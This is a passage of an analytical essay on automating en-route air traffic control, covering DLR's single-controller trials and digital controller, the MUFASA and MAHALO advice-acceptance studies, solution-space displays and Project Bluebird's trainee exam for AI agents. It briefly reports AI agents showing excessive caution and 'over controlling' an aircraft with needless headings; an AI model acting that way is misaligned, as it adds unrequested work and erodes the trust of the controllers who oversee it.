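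The lone controllers and the teams also had different equipment. Lone controllers could send routine instructions to every aircraft by data link, while the teams relied mainly on the radio. In the busier runs, speaking on the radio took up 22% of the executive's time in a team and 2% of a lone controller's. The simulated pilots answered data-link messages about as quickly as spoken ones, whereas in real operations an answer usually takes around two minutes. Hunger and colleagues conclude that the data link did most to make single-controller operation possible, and that it would help teams too. The trial therefore shows that one person with new equipment can match two people with old equipment. A fair test of the second person's value would give lone controllers and teams the same data link.

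The trial also gave some indication of what the second person does. Controllers sometimes let aircraft leave the sector at a level other than the one agreed with the next sector. In light traffic this happened 5.8 times a run with a single controller and 4.3 times with a team. In heavier traffic it happened 9.3 times with a single controller and 10 times with a team. Neither difference was statistically significant. The rates were high because the simulated pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected. Hunger and colleagues point out that the attention tool did not highlight wrong exit levels, and that a planner could have caught them.

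A second trial raises a doubt about workload. Hunger and Materne (2025), in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, tested twelve controllers at two traffic levels above 80% of capacity. The controllers rated their workload about the same alone as in a team, but alone they took significantly longer to answer the on-screen prompts for some of those ratings. In the first trial the teams had been slower to answer, and Hunger and colleagues took this as a sign that lone controllers had less to do. By the same reasoning, the lone controllers in the second trial had more to do. Response time may be a poor measure, since people in a team are sometimes slow because they are talking to each other, but DLR would then have to discount it in the first trial too.

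### The digital controller and the 125% figure

The tools added work because somebody had to read them all. DLR therefore developed DIRC, a digital controller that gives instructions to aircraft itself. According to Böhm and colleagues, DIRC handles the flights within its capabilities, while the human controller handles the rest and oversees DIRC's flights. DLR first divided the work by role, with software replacing the planner, but now divides much of it by flight, as Maastricht does. Giving the human whatever the machine cannot do is close to what IFATCA calls left-over design.

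In one version, the digital controller handles all traffic above 36,500 feet and the human controller handles the rest. The digital controller contacts the human when it cannot solve a problem or when one of its aircraft has to descend below that height. People who tried the prototype liked the clear division but found a rigid border unhelpful in an emergency. For example, an aircraft that loses cabin pressure at 38,000 feet descends across the border almost at once.

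DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *Smarter Skies*, a trade-fair announcement, reports that European controllers safely and efficiently handled "up to 125% of declared sector capacity". Two people normally provide the declared capacity, so at 125% one person would be handling two and a half times each team member's nominal share of the traffic.

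Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs or the measure of safety, and "up to" may describe the best run rather than a typical one. The figure may come from a validation with controllers that Bruder's (2024) project presentation, *LOKI*, scheduled for autumn 2025. The figure shows that the traffic is manageable in some conditions, but a regulator would also need to know what happened in the worst run and whether anyone switched off the digital controller during a run. After the first trial, Hunger and colleagues had listed the failure of support systems among the questions still open, along with weather, military airspace and the effect of several lone controllers working next to each other.

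DLR's design process, at least, was thorough. Bruder's team held workshops with controllers from 2022 and surveyed others online before settling on a design. IFATCA, EASA and the German and Austrian air traffic control companies also took part in the project. Maastricht, too, involved its controllers from the beginning. Both projects can fairly claim to have followed a human-centred design process, but that does not establish what the finished job would be like.

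### What a colleague catches

A planner is a useful cross-check because they look at the same traffic for a different reason. When the executive clears an aircraft to the wrong level, the planner may notice because the level doesn't match what they agreed with a neighbouring controller on the telephone. The backup in the British flight-plan failure was not independent in this way.

Software can compare every aircraft with every other once a second, and it doesn't get tired or defer to a senior colleague. Two people who have worked together for years may also share bad habits. A well-designed program would probably catch more simple errors, such as a wrong exit level or a clearance into occupied airspace, than a human planner would. Fitts and colleagues favoured this use of machines in 1951.

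But the digital controller also gives instructions, so it needs checking too. If one program uses the same forecast of each aircraft's path to choose clearances and look for conflicts, an error in the forecast will produce a bad clearance and prevent the program from detecting the resulting conflict. The human controller, who has just taken on a colleague's work, is then the only independent check. DLR could reduce this danger with a separate conflict detector that uses different code and, where possible, different data.

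A planner can also hear that the executive's voice has become hurried, ask why an aircraft is turning, take over the telephone, or fetch a supervisor. The lone controller at Zurich in 2002 had nobody to do this. A program could detect some signs of trouble by counting unanswered calls or slow responses, but it would also need somebody to alert. A centre that saves staff by removing planners would therefore have to keep some of them on call nearby and include them in its costs.

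Researchers could measure how much of the cross-check the software replaces. They could play recordings of real mistakes, including those a planner caught in time, to new two-person teams and to the digital partner, then compare what each detects and how early. DLR could learn what the digital partner lacks from the errors that only the people catch.

### Where both designs stand

Both projects still need to improve how they keep controllers informed. The Delft software did not display its planned actions, and controllers stopped looking at its flights. DLR's prototype explains each problem in words and on a copy of the radar picture, but Böhm and colleagues found that these explanations also distract people. Four controllers and six other experts answered the digital controller's requests on a second display, then returned to the main picture to find what had changed. They took about 19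 seconds over each request and noticed roughly two-thirds of the changes. Most wanted everything on one screen. The test was small and used still images. The next section describes later experiments on how far explanations help.

Controllers have a real choice in the Maastricht design if they keep the freedom they had in the experiment. They could refuse to delegate a flight or take back a delegated one at any moment, and they constantly did. Automatic allocation would be faster but would remove part of that freedom. In DLR's design the person also has the final decision, but the number of requests matters. If one arrives every two minutes and takes 19 seconds to handle, requests take up about a sixth of the controller's time before they have dealt with any flights of their own.

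Both designs are weakest in the time they would leave a person to take over after a failure, because both would use up the capacity they gain. Maastricht could use it to run larger or busier sectors with the same staff, and DLR could use it to halve the staff. Hunger and colleagues cite an estimate that a second controller adds 60% to what one can handle, which means an unaided controller could manage 62.5% of a team's capacity. If the digital controller stopped when traffic was at 125% of a team's capacity, the person would have twice the traffic they could manage, as in the earlier example of a failed separation system. DLR's system would need to fail gradually, or a second controller would need to be close enough to sit down and help within a minute or two.

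The greatest advantage of dividing the work by flight is that it preserves controllers' skills. A controller who handles climbs, descents and conflicts every day keeps the skills needed in an emergency, whereas a safeguarder would lose them. During the pandemic, MUAC's controllers had so little traffic that the work became boring, and the centre used intensive simulator training to keep them competent. The advantage shrinks as the software takes more flights, so MUAC would have to decide in advance how many difficult flights a controller needs each week. Trainees may need easy flights as well, since they can hardly begin with the hardest.

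The fifth question, about responsibility, has the least satisfactory answer. In the Delft experiment, controllers were responsible for blue flights they had stopped watching, and DLR has its lone controller oversee every aircraft the machine guides. According to a legal study for ARGOS, liability is likely to move from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence to defective products. That would help a controller after a software error, but it would not obviously help one who overlooked a mixed conflict, because solving it was the controller's job and the software had worked correctly.

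A better arrangement could follow ICAO's rule for TCAS, which transfers authority and responsibility together at a defined moment. When a controller delegates a flight, responsibility for separating it could pass to the company that runs the software. It would return to the controller only after the software had warned of a problem and the controller had had time to act. The company would then have a strong reason to ensure that warnings came early.

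## The MUFASA and MAHALO experiments: will controllers accept the machine's solutions?

Software that advises a controller is only useful if the controller sometimes takes the advice. Rejecting good advice wastes the several seconds spent reading it, but a controller who accepts everything has stopped deciding, even if every clearance still needs a click. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, call the aim calibrated trust, meaning that the controller's trust matches the software's real strengths and limits. Too much trust leads to *over-reliance*, in which people accept bad advice, and too little leads to *under-reliance*, in which they reject good advice.

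An acceptance rate doesn't show whether controllers are rejecting flawed advice or good advice. Suppose software gives 100 pieces of advice, five of them flawed, and two controllers each accept 91. One rejects four of the flawed ones and, out of caution, five good ones. The other accepts all five flawed ones and rejects nine good ones that looked unfamiliar.

Researchers have concentrated on acceptance because several earlier tools for solving conflicts failed when controllers would not use them. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, argued that this was partly because the algorithms calculated a mathematically optimal solution, such as the shortest route, whereas controllers rely on rules of thumb. *Strategic conformance* is Westin's term for how closely a machine's solution matches the way the individual controller would solve the problem. Two SESAR projects, MUFASA and MAHALO, tested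 whether greater conformance would make controllers more willing to accept the machine's advice.

### Controllers judging their own solutions

Nobody could build software that reliably solved conflicts like a particular person, so the MUFASA team used no conflict-solving software at all. The experiment took four weeks:

1. Sixteen controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, solved short traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario had one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic as a distraction. The team showed every scenario four times, rotated and with the waypoints renamed so that nobody would recognise it.
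2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. In the last week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by turning the other aircraft.
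4. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and then rated how far they agreed with it.

None of them reported recognising their own work. The table shows Westin's results, along with those for busy and light traffic. Agreement is measured on a standardised scale where zero is the average.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Busy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
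| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

Controllers clearly preferred advice that matched their own approach, but they still rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that repeated their own solutions (61 according to another summary, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*). Controllers might therefore reject about a quarter of the advice even from software that imitated them perfectly.

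More worryingly, busy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as familiarity did, though the advice was no better. Westin suspected that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a control centre that saw acceptance rise with traffic might wrongly conclude that its controllers had come to trust the tool.

MUFASA measured how often controllers rejected good advice (under-reliance), but it could not measure how often they would accept bad advice (over-reliance), because every suggestion worked and the controllers knew this in advance. The conditions were also artificial. The simulator ran at four times normal speed, and all the aircraft stayed at one level, so controllers could not solve a conflict by changing level. The controllers averaged only two and a half years' experience.

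The team also tested two degrees of authority for the software. In some runs the advice lapsed if the controller did nothing for 15 seconds, and in others the software carried it out. These settings correspond to steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. The difference had no detectable effect, because the controllers nearly always answered before the time ran out.

### Why they disagreed with themselves

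In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed up on the rejections in a study of fourteen Swedish participants, nine of them trainees. They considered three explanations: controllers might be inconsistent, might distrust machines, or might not see enough on the display to judge the advice.

Controllers' inconsistency probably explains part of it. All fourteen met the same right-angle conflict four times, and ten solved it in the same general way each time. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. When Westin pooled the recordings from all the studies, controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as passing in front or behind, but not in the direction or size of a turn. An exact replay of a heading that a controller had chosen a month earlier could therefore look slightly wrong to that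 controller.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. In questionnaires the controllers favoured the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference, and they sometimes accepted advice they disagreed with. The test had only five participants, and part of one participant's data was lost, so it could only have detected a very large bias.

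The nine trainees compared two displays and understood the more detailed one better. They also solved more conflicts by adjusting speed when they used it. Software that learns a controller's style is therefore partly learning the effects of the display, and may need retraining whenever the display changes.

### What a solution space shows

Both displays were versions of the *solution space*, which shows all the safe headings and speeds for an aircraft instead of recommending one. In the crossing example from the first section, both aircraft are 60 miles from the point where their tracks meet. When the controller selects the northbound aircraft, a ring appears around it. Each direction on the ring is a possible heading, each distance from the centre is a possible speed, and colour marks every combination that would bring the two aircraft within 5 miles of each other.

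At the current speed, the coloured zone runs from about 7 degrees left of the current heading to about 7 degrees right. Any heading further left takes the aircraft behind the eastbound one, and any heading further right takes it in front. On the current heading, the zone runs from about 400 to 506 knots, so the controller can see that a realistic change of speed won't be enough.

The coloured zone is a wedge. Its tip is the other aircraft's speed and heading, it opens towards that aircraft's position, and its half-angle is

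α = arcsin(m / R)

where m is the minimum separation and R the distance between the aircraft. At 85 miles apart, as in the example, α is 3.4 degrees. Two minutes before the crossing the aircraft are 21 miles apart, and α has grown to nearly 14. The controller can see the options closing.

Now suppose a third aircraft blocks every heading from 5 to 20 degrees left. Passing behind would take a left turn of more than 20 degrees, while a turn of 8 degrees to the right would pass safely in front. If software proposes turning right, the controller can see why it did not choose the more usual left turn.

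Engineers call this approach *ecological interface design*, in which the display shows the limits that the work imposes and leaves the operator to choose within them. In *Designing for Joint Human-Automation Cognition Through a Shared Representation*, Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2013) proposed that people and software should work from the same picture. Their display showed where a controller could add a waypoint so that the aircraft avoided other traffic and still reached the sector border on time. The software would place its own waypoints under the same limits, so the controller could check its advice at a glance. They expected this to improve understanding and acceptance, but had so far evaluated it only informally.

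Maastricht introduced a solution-space display called LORD in its working control room in 2024, according to *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026). Such displays keep the controller solving problems, which advice does not necessarily do. But under heavy workload, several MUFASA controllers felt "driven" by the display and found themselves reacting to it instead of assessing the traffic. The display also can't show why software chose one safe heading over another.

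### MAHALO: imitation and explanation compared

MAHALO, which ran until 2022, investigated whether advice should resemble the controller's own solution, come with an explanation, or both. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes the possible combinations. It calls an AI "peculiar" if it does something strange for reasons the controller understands, and "confusing" if it does the right thing for reasons the controller can't see. Explanations should matter most when the advice is unfamiliar.

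The main results are in Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers from Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers could use the data from 32. Most had far more experience than the MUFASA group. Each solved 36 conflicts by hand, and the team used the recordings to prepare three kinds of advice:

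- *Personal* advice followed the individual controller's habits.
- *Group* advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. It worked from pictures of the solution space and chose which aircraft to turn and by how much, in steps of about five degrees.
- *Optimised* advice came from software that ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

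The researchers planned to train a network for each controller, but thirty-six conflicts were too few to make one reliable. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and wrote the personal advice from those. MAHALO therefore tested personal advice, but did not show that a machine can learn one controller's style from a few hours of work.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn for each conflict. They saw the suggestion as a line on the radar, either alone, with the solution space, or with the solution space and a written explanation that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. The team used two conflicts, with crossing angles of 68 and 134 degrees, and showed each under all nine combinations of advice and explanation.

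| Controllers and crossing angle | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall winner |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

In the first Italian conflict, the controllers preferred the optimised advice to the personal advice, which was based on their own habits. They also judged the optimised advice closer to their own way of working. They changed its passing distance by about half a mile on average, compared with 1.6 miles for the personal advice. MUFASA's results had suggested that controllers would always prefer the personal advice.

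Part of the reason is that the "optimised" advice differed between countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a small gap between aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for a much larger one. The personal advice was also unreliable, because it was based on six solutions to each conflict and most controllers had varied theirs. Advice that imitates a controller poorly may be worse than good advice that doesn't try to.

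More explanation did not significantly increase acceptance or agreement overall, and the trend was slightly negative. Westin and colleagues think this is because the explanation revealed the intended passing distance. A controller who prefers 7 miles has a reason to object on learning that the software is aiming for 10.5. When the researchers split the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the optimised one, those who were close generally responded as well or better with more explanation, while the others tended to respond worse.

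This is plausible but tentative. The groups had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers formed them after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation gave 84 possible comparisons, so about four could look significant by chance. The researchers found eleven, ten of them in the expected direction.

If the interpretation is right, the disappointing result is good news, because an explanation should make people less willing to accept advice that doesn't suit the situation. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the EU's official summary of the project, makes the same point: if the software worked badly, seeing its reasoning clearly should make people accept its advice less often. A developer who judges explanations by how often people accept the advice will end up with persuasive explanations.

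A small study from November 2026 shows what useful disagreement looks like. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents run a simulated sector, with a display that marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account. The controllers noticed that one agent was worried about an aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They had found a specific fault, excessive caution, that an engineer could correct. (Whether an AI controls traffic in ways that controllers recognise is a subject for the next section.)

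### Software that plans in the same space

Software's decisions are easier to explain if they are based on things a controller can see. Vaiopoulos (2023), in *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, tested a display that drew the software's plans and the reasons for them on the radar picture. Fifteen working controllers from Maastricht understood the plans from the drawings, but they saw only still images. Their ratings of the display also correlated with their attitudes to new technology in general, so the ratings may reflect those attitudes as much as the design.

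In 2026, Zou and colleagues built a planning algorithm based on the solution space. It finds every point the aircraft could reach from its current position without a conflict, then repeats the step from the promising ones. This produces a branching tree of possible routes, from which the algorithm picks one that adds little delay. The route can have up to five turning points, none sharper than 60 degrees. In principle, a controller could see from the tree which routes the algorithm evaluated and which aircraft blocked the others.

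The researchers tested the method on a Maastricht sector with 20 aircraft, all at the same level and all entering at once, which is much harder than normal traffic. The version they recommend took 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft on a laptop, fast enough that a controller could drag a route across the screen and see the consequences immediately. It found a conflict-free path for 98.95% of aircraft, with an average delay of 15 seconds. With only one turning point allowed, the share fell to 91.25%.

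A rate of 98.95% means that 21 of the 2,000 simulated aircraft had no safe route and stayed on their original one. Many of those conflicts would be easy to solve by changing level, which the algorithm can't yet do. It also assumes constant speeds, instant turns and perfectly predictable flight, so a real system would need wider margins. No controllers have tested it yet. Zou and colleagues claim only that someone can inspect the program's steps, not that people actually understand the program.

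### Trials with working controllers

JARVIS, another SESAR project, is testing a more modest kind of imitation, in which an assistant ranks conflict-free solutions from an Airbus program by what controllers are likely to prefer. The team collected training data between May and July 2024, according to *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024) from ENAC, the French civil aviation university. In March 2025, eight licensed en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, tried the assistant in a simulator, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

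The controllers worked with the Airbus program alone, with a ranking based on expert judgement, and with a ranking learned from controllers' behaviour. The earlier experiments lacked this comparison. If the learned ranking does no better than the experts' rules, there is little reason to collect data on how individuals work. ENAC (2025) planned a second session for that May and promised results by the end of the year. Eight people are too few to establish a small difference between two rankings, though they can reveal serious problems with a tool.

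Ranking also limits the harm imitation can do. As long as the underlying program has checked every option for safety, a bad habit in the training data can push a better solution down the list but can't add an unsafe one.

Some advice arrives early enough for a proper explanation. In *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested software that forecasts complicated traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes changes of level, speed or route. Flow managers, controllers and supervisors took part in the simulations. Unlike a controller with four minutes left, a flow manager with an hour's notice can read the reasons and telephone a colleague about them.

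### Copying habits and spending attention

The case for imitation is partly about time. CORDIS points out that advice gives controllers an extra task, because they have to read it and compare it with their own plan. Let S be the time a controller needs to solve a conflict unaided, C the time needed to check a suggestion, and p the share of suggestions the controller rejects and then solves from scratch. Advice saves time only if C + pS < S, or

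C < (1 − p) · S

At MUFASA's rejection rates, advice saves time only if checking it takes less than 57% of the solving time when it comes from a colleague, or less than 75% when it repeats the controller's own solution. For a conflict that takes 20 seconds to solve, those limits are about 11 and 15 seconds. Imitating the controller therefore leaves more time for checking. The danger is that controllers will skip the check because the solution is familiar.

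Westin warned that controllers can come to trust personalised software regardless of how well it performs, and thought personalisation most useful while a new tool was being introduced. Software that copies a controller's decisions also copies the bad ones. If a controller always leaves 10.5 miles between aircraft when 7 would do, the software would turn the northbound aircraft by 14 degrees instead of 9, using up airspace that planners hope to gain. It would also copy a controller who leaves too little space.

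Software trained to imitate a controller is also a weaker check on that controller's decisions. It may miss what the controller misses, much as the identical backup in the British flight-plan failure shared the main system's flaw. Its agreement would then give false reassurance.

Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the controller sets a preferred passing distance and the software optimises everything else. This is probably the best use of MAHALO's results. It needs one number instead of months of recordings, the control centre can set a safe range for it, and a controller who reads "aiming for 8 miles, as you set" has little extra to take in. It would not capture every difference in style, though. Some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly, while MAHALO's advice always moved only one.

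Written reasons are better suited to training and review than to the last minutes before a conflict. Pham and colleagues similarly argue that in urgent situations people need to see what the software is doing, while explanations mainly help them predict its behaviour next time. DLR's test of requests on a second screen also supports keeping urgent information short and on the radar picture.

Like the monitoring experiments, these experiments were too short to measure skills. None of them included deliberately bad advice, so it remains unknown how often a tired controller would approve a plausible mistake. MAHALO's participants were at least suitably cautious. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, they were willing to use the system but reluctant to accept its solutions without inspecting them.

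Employers could easily discourage that caution. Pham and colleagues want the software to log its recommendations and reasons so that investigators can review them after an incident. The log would also record each time a controller rejected advice that would have worked. A controller who expects to answer for rejections but never for acceptances has a strong reason to accept the advice. Supervisors who use such logs should examine accepted advice just as closely, including on days when nothing went wrong.

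## Project Bluebird: giving an AI the trainee controller's exam

The MUFASA and MAHALO teams asked controllers whether they would accept a machine's solutions, whereas the British team behind Project Bluebird has asked the instructors who examine trainee controllers whether such solutions are good enough. The project is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of Exeter. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, the team has more than 40 experts, who are developing AI agents (programs that choose clearances) to help and perhaps advise controllers in future.

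Carvell and colleagues blame the slow progress of automation partly on academics, who simplify air traffic control to suit their preferred techniques. A program that keeps aircraft apart at a single level, with no wind and instant turns, does not solve the problem controllers face. The Bluebird team therefore adopted an existing legal standard, the basic course that every NATS trainee has to pass.

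### A copy of London's airspace

The agents work in a digital twin, a simulation built from a real system's records that can track the system as it changes. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the 32 sectors that London Area Control manages, based on more than 20 million flights since 2016. A researcher gives the agent one or more sectors. Aircraft that enter those sectors become simulated and follow the agent's clearances, while traffic elsewhere replays as it happened.

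The team made the simulation uncertain on purpose. An agent receives a wind forecast, but the aircraft fly in a "true" wind that the agent can't read. Simulated pilots can respond late, and climbs and descents vary as they do in the radar records. For a descending Boeing 737-800, the most common airliner in this airspace, the twin's best prediction of the rate of descent is off by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model.

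For the exam, the team also copied Medway, the fictional sector in which NATS trains its students. To check the copy, they fed it the instructions that real trainees had given in the test exercises. The simulated aircraft ended up, on average, within about a quarter of a mile and 40 feet of where they had been in the college's simulator, which is close enough to keep the conflicts the instructors had designed. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) do not yet claim to have assured the twin as a whole, but they list the evidence this would need in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*.

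### The exam

The course lasts five months and covers six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. British regulations set its objectives. Practical exercises can test 39 of these objectives, such as "Identify separation problems". The researchers adapted these into Machine Basic Training in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors over a year.

Agents can practise on about 30 exercises as often as their developers like. Three more, each lasting 30 minutes, stay hidden until the exam. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every area on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no pass mark, and the assessor looks for patterns, so a small isolated slip seldom fails a candidate but a repeated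 flaw in technique may. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass, and the college expects its students to get mostly full marks.

A trainee who passes the exam goes on to advanced training and is still a long way from a licence, so an agent that passed would have shown the competence of a promising student.

### Two candidates

The team entered two agents. *Hawk* follows rules that its developers drew from training materials, interviews with experts and instructors' comments on its practice runs. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising level sooner. Hawk decides on one clearance at a time and does not plan beyond it.

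*Falcon* plans each flight's whole path through the sector as a series of waypoints and levels. It generates many variations of a plan, keeps the better ones, and varies those in turn until it has an efficient path that meets its safety and exit requirements. When several aircraft affect one another, it adjusts their plans together.

| Agent and exam | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
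|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon got its one good grade for meeting the agreed exit levels, which it always did because its developers had written them into the problem as fixed requirements. Instructors rated its controlling lower because it used highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable methods they teach. Matching those methods is a form of strategic conformance, measured against a profession rather than one controller. Hawk scored better on controlling in the individual runs because its rules came from controllers.

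The written reports were probably more useful to the developers than the grades, because they identified faults that a count of conflicts would not have revealed. In January the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors, and that short-term plans ignored the wider situation. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

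In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had to limit how far ahead one of the agents planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blamed processing power rather than the method, and said that "a pass or fail wasn't the aim". His distinction is fair, but students who could solve the problem with a little more time also fail the exam.

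Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's three satisfactory grades out of four as close to a pass. I would be less generous if the remaining area is safety, because good planning doesn't make up for unsatisfactory safety.

### Maintained and ensured separation

Falcon failed on safety even though it never lost separation in its three tests. The assessor noted that Hawk also never lost separation, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation.

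Controllers have *maintained* separation if no two aircraft actually came too close. They have *ensured* it if they followed the method from the first section and gave clearances that would keep the aircraft apart without further instructions, for any plausible wind and pilot reaction time.

Suppose a Boeing 737 at 37,000 feet needs to descend to 31,000, and another airliner is coming towards it at 34,000 feet, 80 miles ahead. As in the earlier head-on example, the two will be less than 5 miles apart in 4.7 minutes, so the 737 has to be at 33,000 feet or lower by then. At the expected 1,500 feet a minute, it will descend those 4,000 feet in 2.7 minutes. An agent that clears it straight down to 31,000 feet leaves a margin of two minutes, and on most days the descent causes no problem.

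The two aircraft lose separation if the pilot takes half a minute to start descending and then descends 566 feet a minute more slowly than predicted, which is only the twin's average error. The 4,000-foot descent then takes 4.3 minutes, or 4.8 with the delay. A controller who was watching could still turn one of the aircraft, provided the radio worked and nothing else needed attention.

Trainees are taught to clear the 737 only to 35,000 feet and give it the rest of the descent after the two aircraft have passed. If the descent is slow or the radio fails, the 737 stays 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. This method takes one more instruction and keeps the 737 at 35,000 feet for about four minutes, which may make it miss its exit level. Safety and coordination therefore conflict here, and requiring a program to meet its exit levels exactly favours sending the aircraft straight through. That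 may partly explain Falcon's grades.

A program that checks every pair of aircraft once a second has less need of this standard than a controller who can get distracted, but pilots will still be slow, radios will still fail, and the program itself may stop. If it does, ensured separation gives the controller who takes over more time, as in the earlier storm example. So although examiners grade the machine working alone, the safety grade is the part of the exam most relevant to the human role.

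### How much three half-hours can show

The exam depends on its examiners' judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether the examiners agreed. They had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 replayed runs, a mix of runs by human trainees and by agents. Spearman's rho averaged 0.59 across pairs of instructors, where 1 means that two instructors put the runs in the same order and 0 means that their orders were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

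These two figures are nearly the same fact. If m instructors rank the same runs without ties, then

mean rho = (m · W − 1) / (m − 1)

and with seven instructors a W of 0.64 gives a rho of 0.58. When the researchers shuffled the grades at random, agreement fell far below the measured values, so the instructors really were responding to the same things. They were also as consistent about machines as about people, which matters more for this purpose.

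Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. I'd call it moderate, since a correlation of 0.59 means two instructors' rankings share only about a third of their variation. The usual formula for combining examiners gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the average of three instructors watching the same run. The exam assigns one instructor to a run, so adding two more would be an easy improvement.

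The length of the exam is a bigger limit. If an agent controls traffic for an hour and a half without losing separation, its true rate of losses could still be as high as two an hour, at the usual 95% confidence. The college passes people after the same exam, but it has already watched them for five months and will keep watching them during later training. It also knows from experience what people can probably do next if they handle three difficult exercises. Nobody has that experience with software, which may manage a difficult case and fail an easy one. The British flight-plan system, for example, had worked for years before one valid plan stopped it.

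Hawk's improvement also needs careful interpretation. The copy of the college's exam has three test exercises, so Hawk appears to have taken the same three twice, and its developers had read the reports on the first attempt. The changes they made were general and should help on other exercises, but a new set would show whether they do.

NATS also tests how people learn. In autumn 2025 it used BLADE, a version of the digital twin, to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Candidates control traffic in short runs with feedback in between, and assessors watch how they respond to the feedback (NATS, *Innovation outside the ops room*, 2026). In Hawk's case, its programmers responded to the feedback by changing the system, which took seven months.

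### What the exam leaves out

The researchers excluded two of the six areas, communication and human factors. For trainees, human factors include their attitude to training and how well they recover from a mistake. Carvell and colleagues intend to work out what the equivalent would be for a machine.

They left out parts of the other areas too. The agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance, so an agent graded satisfactory in coordination has kept to agreements but has never negotiated one. The agent doesn't have to listen for mistakes in pilots' readbacks. It can also send several instructions at once, whereas a controller on the radio has to choose which aircraft to speak to first. These omissions are reasonable in a first version, but much of what is missing is work that controllers do with other people.

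The exam therefore measures the machine's competence but doesn't address the job of the person working beside it. Carvell and colleagues argue that it is still a foundation for teamwork. They say a person and a machine can't share a task if the machine is really performing a simpler one. If both learn to the same standard, a controller has some idea of what to expect from the machine and can recognise when it departs from good practice.

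Fieldwork in two British control rooms gives this argument some support. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers take shortcuts with colleagues they know well and work more formally with new ones. With new colleagues they rely on what the researchers call institutional trust, the knowledge that they all qualified through the same training and checks. An exam could give software a similar starting point, but it could not replace the months of working together through which controllers adjust their trust in each other.

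*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports that when controllers watched the two agents at work, their trust depended on the quality of the agents' work as well as its safety. They found Hawk easier to follow, but were baffled when it kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route, which they called "over controlling". They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, but found them "a lot to interpret". They became more negative about an agent each time it repeated a mistake, and could understand an agent perfectly well without trusting it.

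I think humans and machines need shared standards to work side by side, because each has to predict what the other will do. Shared standards are less obviously necessary when a machine has a task to itself. TCAS has never had to control a sector the way a good trainee would, but pilots obey it because its job is narrow and there is a clear rule about its authority.

The people who would work with the agents don't yet have a defined job. Procter and Rouncefield describe two possibilities. In one, the agent controls the sector and a controller steps in when its proposed action is inappropriate. In the other, the controller does the work and accepts or rejects the agent's advice. They warn that the first could erode skills, and point out that British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their qualification for a sector. If agents took over, the CAA would have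 to decide whether time spent watching an agent counts towards those hours.

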